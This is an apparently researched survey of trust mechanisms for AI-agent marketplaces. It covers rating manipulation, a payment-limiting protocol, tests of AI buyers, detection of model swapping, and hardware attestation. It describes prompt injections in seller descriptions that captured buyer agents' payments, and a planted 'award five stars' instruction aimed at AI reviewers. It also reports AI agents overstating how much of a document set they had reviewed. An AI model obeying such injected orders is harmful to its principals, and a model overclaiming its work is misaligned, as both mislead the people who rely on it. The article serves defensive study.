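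On the fourth condition, the study compares the cost of manipulation with the payments that agents receive. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute to them, the median had received 70 cents in total. The median agent needed one extra rating to reach an average of 90, and 70 cents is 259 times what that rating would cost. Still, 70 cents is a small prize, and past income is a poor guide to what a cheat could steal. The study also doesn't show that customers chose agents by their average rating. For the visa checker, the condition fails whatever the ratio, because passport scans are at stake.

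### Reviewers with the same first funder

Every blockchain wallet needs a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send the first amount. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same first funder, including across different blockchains, because an operator who creates 500 fake customers will probably fund them all from one place.

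| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Reviewers who share a funder may be unrelated, because two strangers who buy currency on the same exchange may receive it from the same exchange wallet. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but exchanges commonly send currency to customers from ordinary wallets. The researchers do not report excluding those wallets, so some of the flagged reviewers may be unrelated customers of the same exchange.

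The risk of such errors looks greatest on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers wrote fewer than three ratings each on average and the others wrote about eleven. The flagged reviewers could be ordinary people who bought currency on an exchange and rated an agent or two, or fake customers that an operator used once and discarded. Repeating the count without known exchange wallets would have helped to tell these apart.

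The evidence of coordination is much stronger on BSC. One source funded 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. This pattern is unlikely if the source was an exchange and the wallets belonged to 20 unrelated customers.

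The method can also miss coordinated reviewers. On Base, someone funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, so the rule didn't cover them. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Xiong and colleagues found this group only by tracing the contract's payments back to the person who had ordered them.

Coordinated ratings aren't always fraudulent, because a monitoring service might use many wallets to post automatic test results. Their effect on scores gives some clue to their purpose. For BSC agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones raised scores by a median of 9 points, which would be odd if they were meant to promote those agents. The flagged ratings on Ethereum look more like deliberate promotion. Removing them lowered scores by a median of 11 points, and by 16 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service,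 which are the ones a customer might hire.

Ratings with a proof of payment were no less likely to come from flagged reviewers. On Base, 713 of the 770 such ratings did. Xiong and colleagues point out that a reviewer can put anything in the proof-of-payment field. But most of the entries referred to genuine transfers: 669 cited an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went to the escrow contract used by the Virtuals marketplace. Operators may have been hiring their own agents, or a platform may have funded its customers' wallets, in which case the method flagged genuine buyers. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

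The percentages are better read as the share of reviewers with a suspicious link than as the share of fake reviewers. A hiring agent still has good reason to distrust the average ratings, particularly on BSC and Base, where most rated agents have ratings only from reviewers with such links.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the registries:

- Define one test for whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders.
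- Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and create one standard tag for an overall rating.
- Replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed average, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least show how many ratings do.
- Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for example with a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
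- Provide a default filter against Sybil attacks, including a limit on the combined influence of wallets with the same funder.

They also advise against carrying scores from one blockchain to another until these protections exist, since ratings faked on the cheapest blockchain would otherwise spread to the rest.

The fixed scales would be the easiest improvement and would make honest ratings much more useful. The other changes would make cheating harder to varying degrees. One absurd rating has little effect on a median, but 500 fake customers would still outweigh 20 real ones. Proof of payment adds little when an operator can pay itself. A limit per funder would catch the 20 wallets on BSC, but it would also reduce the influence of honest customers who use the same large exchange. A cheat could also get around the limit by spreading withdrawals over several exchanges.

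In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, the makers of AgentBond describe their own addition, in which providers put down a deposit that goes to the customer if the provider fails. The deposit is useful. AgentBond also computes an agent's reputation from completed escrow jobs and disputes. Here too, an operator can fake a reputation by being its own customer, so the makers are wrong to argue that nobody can fake it because every entry is a blockchain transaction.

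The Validation Registry could offer stronger evidence than ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no copy of it on any of the three main networks, and the revised version of their study still lists its launch as pending. QuickNode's April 2026 list of contract addresses includes a third registry on test networks, where developers try out software using currency with no value. One validator in the *ERC-8004* thread, AgentChain, runs on such a network. A worker deposits money and posts a result, which anyone has at least 24 hours to dispute. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which a contract can check. This process could show that the visa checker ran a particular program correctly, but not that the program's advice was right.

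The researchers sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and made recommendations for its next revision. In October, Zhang and colleagues still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard and mentioned no new version that fixes the scores.

### AgentValve: limiting payments instead of scores

Zhang and colleagues' protocol, AgentValve, limits how much money honest buyers can have at risk with dishonest providers, however good those providers' ratings look. It doesn't try to repair the average rating. Like Bazaar, it treats trust as capacity in a network of links and allows a payment only if the links between buyer and seller have enough capacity for it.

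Suppose the travel agent has a $10 link to firm A, and firm A has a $6 link to a visa checker that charges $2.

1. The travel agent asks a program called a pathfinder for a route to the checker. Anyone can run a pathfinder, and a wrong answer does no harm because a contract on the blockchain checks the route.
2. If every link has enough free capacity, the contract sends the $2 to the checker and reserves $2 of capacity on each link. It does all of this in one transaction, so two buyers can't use the same capacity at once.
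3. The travel agent reports whether the job went well, and the contract releases the reserved capacity or removes it for good.

| | Travel agent to A | A to checker | Travel agent to checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job | $10 | $6 | none |
| Awaiting feedback | $8 free, $2 reserved | $4 free, $2 reserved | none |
| After good feedback | $10 | $6 | $2 |
| After neutral feedback, or none by the deadline | $10 | $6 | none |
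| After bad feedback | $8 | $4 | none |

The contract reserves trust rather than money. The checker receives the $2 at the start and keeps it even after bad feedback, so AgentValve can't replace escrow. It is meant to limit how many such losses can happen at once.

Let *C* be the total capacity of all links from honest agents to a cheat's agents. Each payment reserves its full value, so the payments awaiting feedback, plus any more the contract would accept at that moment, can't total more than *C*. As with Bazaar, extra identities don't raise this limit.

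Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype of AgentValve by attaching up to 10,000 fake identities to parts of a trust network. The possible loss stayed at *C*, but it grew to 10,000 times *C* under two simpler policies that converted the total number or value of good reports into a spending limit. Those policies had no defence against fake identities, so the comparison favours AgentValve. The constant loss also follows from the proof, so the test mainly shows that the software behaves as predicted.

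### Losses over time

The limit applies at any one moment, and Zhang and colleagues stress that it doesn't cap total losses over time. If a buyer hasn't noticed a fraud by the feedback deadline, the contract treats the job as neutral and releases the capacity for the cheat to use again. A longer deadline would give the traveller more time to discover bad advice, but it would also lock up honest providers' capacity for longer.

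Passport scans are a bigger problem, because AgentValve, like Bazaar, counts only the price of the job. A new provider can buy its first capacity by paying a nonrefundable fee of the same size. This rule is sensible for money, because a cheat has to spend $100 for the chance to take $100. But a thief who pays $2 to join can earn $2 from the first visa check and keep a copy of the passport, losing little more than transaction fees. If the advice seems fine, the customer gives good feedback, and the thief can use the same capacity to take the next customer's passport.

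Dishonest buyers can also pay honest providers and then leave bad feedback to destroy capacity that other buyers need. AgentValve limits this by capping the number of links in a path and by requiring buyers to earn capacity through real payments to honest agents. If a path can have six links, every dollar an attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most five dollars of capacity between honest agents. The attack would be cheaper if an honest provider refunded the payment, which might happen. A buyer can also withhold feedback so that capacity stays reserved until the deadline, then reserve it again.

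### Cost and coverage

A payment over a single link costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, depending on the network's fees, which is about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer and 2% to 10% of the price of a two-dollar visa check. Good feedback adds one to seven cents. Longer routes cost more, but a buyer with enough direct capacity from earlier jobs can use a single link. The average x402 payment in Jin and colleagues' count was 5.5 cents, so these fees would be too high for much of today's trade, though a cheaper blockchain would reduce them.

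The present market may also have too few links. Zhang and colleagues used about six months of transfers between owners of registered agents on Ethereum to build a trust network of 1,055 owners and 1,628 links. Only 1.8% of possible buyer-seller pairs had any path between them. The researchers tried 100 payments of up to about $12 between pairs that had a path. AgentValve accepted 41 when it allowed four paths of up to six links each, and 50 when it allowed eight paths of up to ten links each.

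Real buyers might do worse, because the researchers treated every past transfer as a job that had satisfied the customer. The network was also fragile, since removing its most important link cut off 12% of connected pairs. In a larger artificial network, with 8,192 agents and six links from each, AgentValve accepted all test payments under the looser limits. AgentValve would therefore work better in a mature market, but today it would turn away many honest sellers.

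### Who gets trusted first

AgentValve needs some participants that everyone can trust from the start, which Zhang and colleagues call TrustRoots. Whoever sets up the system chooses them and gives them their first links to other agents. New providers buy capacity from a TrustRoot, and a new buyer can make its first purchase through one without any links of its own. Anyone can then join without approval, but the initial choice of TrustRoots matters about as much as the choice of pre-trusted peers in EigenTrust.

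The proof assumes that every TrustRoot is honest. A dishonest one could pay an accomplice, report that the job went well and get the money back privately. Each round would enlarge the link between them, so new buyers who entered through that TrustRoot could send the accomplice larger and larger payments. AgentValve would then no longer put a fixed limit on those buyers' losses.

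## Experiments with AI buyers: how models use ratings and claims

AgentValve can limit how much money a buyer risks, but the travel agent's language model still has to choose a visa checker. An honest rating helps only if the model uses it and gives it sensible weight against price and other evidence. The model must also avoid mistaking a claim in a seller's own description, such as "rated 4.9 by 10,000 travellers", for a real rating. Researchers have tested AI buyers in simulated markets since 2025, and a model that does well on one of these points can do badly on another.

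### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI agents buy from other AI agents in an experimental market that Microsoft built and announced in November 2025. Each buying agent represented a customer who wanted, for example, a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent could search a directory, question the restaurants' agents, receive offers and pay. It had to find the lowest-priced order that met every requirement, and an order that missed any of them had no value. A second market offered building contractors. The researchers ran each market at two sizes: 33 customers with 99 businesses, and 100 customers with 300 businesses.

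One set of experiments tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three open models as buyers. When the buyers received only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Longer lists led to worse choices. With 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figure may not reflect its normal performance.

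Buyers also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a shorter account of the project, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87% and GPT-4o 100%. These shares are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably represents about 15 purchases. Even in a sample that small, choosing the first of three offers 14 times out of 15 is very unlikely to be chance. Bansal and colleagues reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The advantage was smaller with GPT-4.1, which took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third's 13%.

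Taking the first offer does no harm if later offers are no better. But a dishonest visa checker could exploit this habit by replying instantly, and the travel agent might pay it before comparing ratings.

### Fake awards and injected orders

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. One version listed fake awards and certificates, another contained invented reviews and customer numbers, and a third warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two more contained prompt injections, one a simple order to choose the restaurant and the other a stronger message that posed as an emergency alert about its competitors.

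| Buyer's model | Fake awards, fake popularity and scare stories | Injected orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | almost no effect | almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | little effect | little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | little effect | the stronger order had some effect in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | some increase in payments to the manipulator | often captured all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | fake awards and popularity clearly worked | often captured all payments |
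| Qwen3-4B | fake awards and popularity clearly worked | often captured all payments |
| Qwen3-14B | too few completed payments to judge | too few completed payments to judge |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model could tell a false award from a real one. A buyer that ignored all awards would do just as well in this test, and it would also ignore a visa firm's genuine licence. The market had no rating system, so the experiment measured how well buyers resisted sellers' claims without measuring how well they used better evidence.

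### What a tenth of a star is worth

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each make nearly 4,000 choices. For every choice, they shuffled the products and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and labels so they could estimate the effect of each separately.

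Their statistical model gives every product a score, and the chance of a purchase rises with the score. If a change adds *β* to the score of a product that the agent would otherwise choose with probability *p*, the new probability is

*p e*^*β* / (1 − *p* + *p e*^*β*).

For Claude Sonnet 4, the site's "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to a product's log-odds of being chosen. This multiplies the odds by *e*^1.06, or about 2.89, so a product with a 10% chance of being chosen rises to 0.289/(0.9 + 0.289), or 24.3%. Every row in the table also assumes a 10% starting chance. The researchers published the first three rows, and the others are calculated from their estimates with the same formula.

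| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 star higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

All three models responded to price, ratings and reviews in the expected direction, but the weights they gave to different factors are harder to justify. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price, although position gives no information about the product. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect, which persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

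GPT-4.1 would accept a 67% higher price for an extra tenth of a star in a product's average rating. That might be reasonable if thousands of honest customers had rated both products, but it would be dangerous in a registry like ERC-8004's, where a few cents' worth of fake ratings can raise an average by a tenth of a star.

The models also sometimes failed to choose the better-rated product. When one product was rated 0.1 higher and was otherwise identical to the rest, GPT-4.1 didn't choose it about 15% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 29% and the older GPT-4o 72%. The models made far fewer errors when the difference in rating was larger.

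The preference for "Overall Pick" makes sense if the platform awards the label honestly. In this experiment, the site controlled the labels. A hiring agent that reads a registry's verdict and a seller's description in the same block of text could mistake one for the other, so the verdict should be in a separate field that sellers can't edit.

Sellers could gain customers by rewording a product description, without any label. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI agent rewrite one product's description in each category, with instructions not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain was statistically significant in only six of the 24 combinations of product and buyer, but it reached 23.6 points in one of them. Rewording can therefore matter even when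 the competing products differ. In the ClawHub experiment, the competing skills were identical, and the one with an extra sentence in its description was chosen 77.6% of the time.

### The price of one sentence

If a model chooses the product with a claim nearly every time, the choice rate can't show how strong the claim's effect is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore measured the effect in money. They showed a model two matched pairs of headphones, added one sentence to the description of one pair, and raised that pair's price until the model chose it half the time. They reversed the display order in half the trials so that a preference for the first option would not favour either product.

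The table gives the extra price that each sentence could offset. Jev is a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer.

| Sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
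| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of poor weighing, because GPT-4o would pay 22% more when the wording was cheerful, even though both sentences give the same fact. But it gave little weight to a coffee machine recommendation from "audio experts", so its choices did depend on whether an endorsement was relevant.

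Low figures can reflect a model's sensitivity to price rather than distrust of the claim. Claude Sonnet usually chose the expert-recommended headphones when prices were equal, but a small increase in their price was enough to make it switch.

Buecheler and colleagues treated every sentence as true, so they did not test whether models can detect lies, but the buyers had only the seller's word for the claims. John Swanson's eBay account, with more than 2,000 real ratings, earned a premium of about 8% from human buyers. Postcards and headphones are too different for a strict comparison, but it is worrying that one unsupported sentence could be worth more than that to GPT-4o. If the result carried over to visa checks, which nobody has tested, a two-dollar checker could charge 43 cents more by claiming 100,000 customers.

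### Buying from sellers who may lie

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies a market for credence goods, which are services whose quality the customer can't easily judge even afterwards, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary. The market for visa checks is very similar. GPT-5.1 played both the experts selling the services and their customers.

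In such a market, prices can show whether an expert has a reason to cheat. A mechanic who makes the same profit on a large repair and a small one gains nothing by recommending the wrong one, but the customer should be suspicious if the large repair is far more profitable. GPT-5.1's customers apparently overlooked this and chose mostly by price. Over repeated rounds, the experts lowered their prices and kept their customers despite widespread fraud. The agents also cooperated much less successfully than people had in similar one-round experiments. Giving them a concern for others' interests made them more honest, but a traveller can't rely on an unknown operator to do that.

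*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added customer ratings, with GPT-4o playing both buyers and sellers. Each seller privately chose its product's quality and what quality to claim. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for later buyers to see. The sellers still misrepresented quality when ratings were the only restraint.

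Deception decreased when sellers could attach a warrant, a deposit that the buyer could claim, less a fixed fee, by showing that the advertisement was false. A seller's profit on each item was

*P* − *C* − *δE*,

where *P* is the price for the advertised quality, *C* is the cost of the real quality and *E* is the deposit. The value of *δ* is 1 after a successful challenge and 0 otherwise. Suppose a good item sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a bad one costs $2. An honest seller earns $4, and a seller who passes off the bad item as good earns $8. With an $8 deposit, a successful challenge reduces the liar's profit to zero.

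Challenges are easy in the simulation because every buyer learns the product's true quality after the sale. The traveller would find it much harder to prove that visa advice was wrong. All the ratings also came from actual buyers, so the experiment did not test whether GPT-4o would recognise 500 fake ones. The invented reviews in Magentic Marketplace came closer to testing this, but they were part of the sellers' own descriptions, so a careful buyer would have an obvious reason to doubt them.

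### Whether newer models buy better

The 2025 experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. Even in those experiments, newer models made fewer simple mistakes. When one product cost 1% less than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper one more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%, while GPT-4.1 missed small discounts about 9% of the time.

The biases have been more persistent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, reports the same broad patterns in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, including position effects that differ by model and a strong response to platform endorsements. An update can also reverse a bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash's position bias moved from the bottom row to the top between a preview and the official release, so a hiring agent's operator would have to repeat any test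 for these biases after each update.

More reasoning seems to make AI buyers less sensitive to the order of offers. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models over 7,000 shopping sessions and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models reasoned little. The AI agents also searched more extensively than human shoppers. The first-offer results from 2025 are therefore a doubtful guide to how current models behave when they have time to reason. There is less reason for optimism about sellers' claims. Buecheler and colleagues found in October 2026 that these had strong effects, although they too tested mostly older models.

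### A fixed rule outside the model

An operator can have an ordinary program make part of the hiring decision instead of the language model. For example, the program could reject every visa checker with fewer than 20 verified jobs or a complaint rate above 2%, then hire the cheapest one left. Boasts and injected orders in the agents' descriptions can't affect the program because it never reads the descriptions. The program can also hold all offers until a deadline, so that agents gain nothing by answering first.

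A program that applies fixed rules can't ask questions, as a model can. In Magentic Marketplace, one of the comparison rules chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu but had no information about amenities. All six proprietary models did better than this rule, even with imperfect search, because they could ask about parking or live music. A model could likewise ask a visa checker whether it covers student visas at a particular consulate. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes keeping separate reputation records for different kinds of work and having a policy engine apply rules to them.

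Twenty jobs is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A checker that makes a serious mistake in one job out of ten has a chance of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

of completing 20 jobs without one. If 100 such checkers applied, about 12 would have spotless records. To be 95% confident that a checker's error rate is below 1%, a customer would need to see about 300 jobs without a mistake. Few newcomers could meet that standard, and it works only if the mistakes come to light.

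The rule also has to define "verified". If it means only that somebody paid, an operator can hire its own agent 20 times for about five cents in transaction fees. In the model from *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), overclaiming collapses once the cost of screening reaches the gain from overclaiming. Five cents is far less than a thief could expect to gain from a stolen passport scan, so the fees alone would be too low to have that effect.

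AI agents may be quick to exploit a rule that rewards lying. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested procedures that pair participants according to their stated preferences. When a procedure let participants gain by misstating their preferences, the agents exploited this thoroughly. Procedures in which participants can never gain by lying worked even better with AI agents than with people. This supports using fixed rules, provided their designers first work out how a seller could gain from false evidence.

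The program could also narrow a hundred checkers to three and give the model only facts in fixed fields for comparison. To guard against position bias, the program could ask the model again with the order changed and treat inconsistent answers as a tie.

### AI agents as reviewers

A job count or complaint rate is only as reliable as the reports it is based on, and in a market of AI agents, other agents will write many of those reports. One clear advantage of AI buyers is that they can file a report after every job, as Cairn's users can do automatically, whereas many of eBay's human buyers left no feedback.

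An AI reviewer may claim to have examined work when it hasn't. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents large collections of documents with planted defects and asked for a one-page brief. In 200 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable produced 128 incomplete reviews, and in 87 of those (68%) they explicitly overstated what they had reviewed. The rate was 56% when an agent had delegated some of the work to helper agents and 74% when it had not. The agents chose when to delegate, so delegation may not explain the difference. Reading a large archive is harder than rating a visa check, and these agents were not rating sellers. But the models are much newer than most of those in the buying experiments, and the result is a good reason not to rely on an AI reviewer's claim that it checked everything.

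A provider can also try to influence the review by including an instruction to award five stars in its reply to the traveller's application. The reviewing model would read that instruction along with the advice. Even 500 honest reviews may add little information if the reviewers all use the same model and overlook the same expired bank statement.

Specific reports would be more useful than star ratings. The travel agent could record which documents the checker examined, which problems it found and how long it took. Weeks later, the agent could add whether the consulate accepted the documents, if someone asked the traveller.

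## Checking what a provider really runs

An AI reviewer can judge a visa checker's answers, but it can't see the program that wrote them. Customers who buy access to language models face a simpler version of this problem. A customer pays for a named model, sends text to a web address and gets text back. The seller can save money by secretly running a cheaper model, so researchers have looked for ways to detect the switch without access to the seller's systems.

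### Comparing samples of output

Language models choose their words partly at random, so even an honest seller's answers to one question will vary. A buyer therefore has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), an early method, uses two sets of answers to the same questions, one from the seller and one from a copy of the model that the buyer trusts. A program measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they match. It then calculates

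*D* = *S*(trusted, trusted) + *S*(seller, seller) − 2*S*(trusted, seller),

where *S* is the average similarity between answers from the two sets in brackets. If the same model wrote both sets, *D* should be close to zero. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the program shuffles the answers between the sets many times. The seller fails if the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

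Gao and colleagues used 25 questions, averaging ten answers to each. Their test detected watermarked or quantized models at a median rate of 77.4%. Quantizing a model means rounding its numbers so that it costs less to run. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave measurably different answers from the models Meta had published. Quantization or a faulty setting also changes the answers, so these differences don't prove that sellers swapped models. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the audit, and all its services passed. The researchers disclose this, and anyone can repeat the test with their published code.

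### How a seller can beat the test

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to defeat such checks in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but they did no better than chance at telling a quantized model from the original. Mixing answers from the original and quantized models also worked. When only 20% of the answers came from a quantized model, the equality test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest seller.

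A seller can also watch for well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because the seller can give it a hidden instruction to call itself Llama. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are much better evidence, but many sellers don't reveal them.

Newer tests do better. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, 50 times for each of five questions. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs even between closely related models. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the very surprising ones.

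| Test | Requests per audit | What the seller did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | altered the model | caught 77.4% (median) |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | used another model for every request | right verdict in over 99% of audits, for four advertised models |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | used another model for 10% of requests | caught at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings |

An audit by Miao and colleagues costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, so a buyer could run one every day. But an honest seller can fail it by adding its own instruction to each request. *API-TAIL* allows for such differences, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But it needs a copy of the advertised model, so it can't check models whose developers keep them private. In one setting, it also never detected an older version of the advertised model that handled 10% of requests.

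*KBF* (2026), which tests what a model does and doesn't know, caught all 155 model swaps that would have saved a seller money and cleared all 16 honest controls. With only 16 controls, though, a test that wrongly flagged one honest seller in six would still clear them all about 5% of the time. A seller may also be able to hide a swap in the middle of a long conversation, because *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model that takes over from another can pick up the earlier model's style from the previous messages.

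### Resellers that mislabel models

Mislabelling seems to be common among unofficial resellers, which offer famous models to people who can't afford them or live where the developer doesn't sell. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. In late 2025 they audited eight models at each of three resellers, and 11 of the 24 offerings failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models.

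In a trial on services whose models the researchers knew, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. At that rate, there would be about one false alarm in 24 checks, so false alarms can't explain the 11 failures. The evidence about which models the resellers used instead is weaker. In the test, two resellers' GPT-5 most closely resembled a small open model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, which is surprisingly good for such a small model. In four other cases, the closest match was a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, which would be an unlikely choice for a reseller trying to cut costs.

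Paying more didn't help. Among the 24 offerings, price had no measurable relationship with lost accuracy.

The visa firm could also be deceived if it buys the strong model it advertises from a reseller, but it could test the reseller with any of these methods. Checking the firm is harder for the travel agent, which sees only finished visa advice. That advice depends on the firm's private instructions and reference material as well as the model, and the travel agent has no trusted copy of the whole checker for comparison. It would need the firm's cooperation for a stronger check.

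### Hardware that signs what it runs

Some processors and graphics chips can produce an attestation of the software they have loaded. For the visa checker, this would work as follows:

1. The operator starts the checker in a protected area of the machine. The processor encrypts the memory there, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads. The graphics chip that runs the model signs a report on its own state.
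3. The processor puts both into one report and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The travel agent checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. It sends the passport scan only if everything matches.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that works this way and takes a machine offline as soon as any check fails.

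The slowdown from confidential computing is small enough for ordinary use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss of 1% to 3% on recent chips with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, but they compared the same machine with protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that two models on an older chip produced 17.7% and 21.1% more text per second without protection. Even the largest of these slowdowns would add little to the price of a two-dollar visa check.

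The bigger problem is that attestations can be forged. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's processors encrypt the same data the same way each time, and the resulting patterns revealed a secret key that the attestations depend on. The researchers could then sign false reports from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. By presenting a report from a different computer, they also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work without protection. An earlier attack on older Intel hardware took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

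Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their protection. This is defensible for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company, whose staff have little reason to attach unauthorized devices to the memory. It is much harder to defend when the visa checker's operator owns the machine and wants to sell the passport scans. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

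Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret from the first generation of AMD chips with this form of protection. An operator who has this secret can forge a valid report for any version of the chip's internal software, including versions that fix known flaws.

One remedy is to accept attestations only from machines in known data centres, and several blockchain projects are introducing such checks. The customer then has to trust the data centre's owner as well as the chip's manufacturer. A customer sending a passport scan is still much better off than if they had to trust an unknown operator.

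A genuine attestation is also useless unless the travel agent knows which code the fingerprint identifies. Somebody has to publish the checker's code, or an auditor has to inspect it and publish that version's fingerprint. Attestation could then show whether an agent is running the version given in its ANS name.

### Proving a computation

An operator can use a cryptographic proof to show which model it ran, without relying on a chip's secrets. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. It runs the model on the customer's input and computes a proof that the answer follows from that input and those parameters. The customer can check the proof without the model, usually in seconds or less. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the parameters secret.

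Computing the proof takes far longer than running the model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a well-known system from 2024, needs 803 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, which takes about ten seconds to produce. The cost is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) gives a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token (a word or part of a word) for a 32-billion-parameter model. For 1,000 tokens, that comes to

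32 billion × 1,000 × 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second ≈ 15 to 24 seconds.

This rate is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's, partly because of better hardware. Sable doesn't yet hide the model's parameters, but a rival system, FlashProve, hides them at a similar speed. Other systems are still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, with 16 tokens of text.

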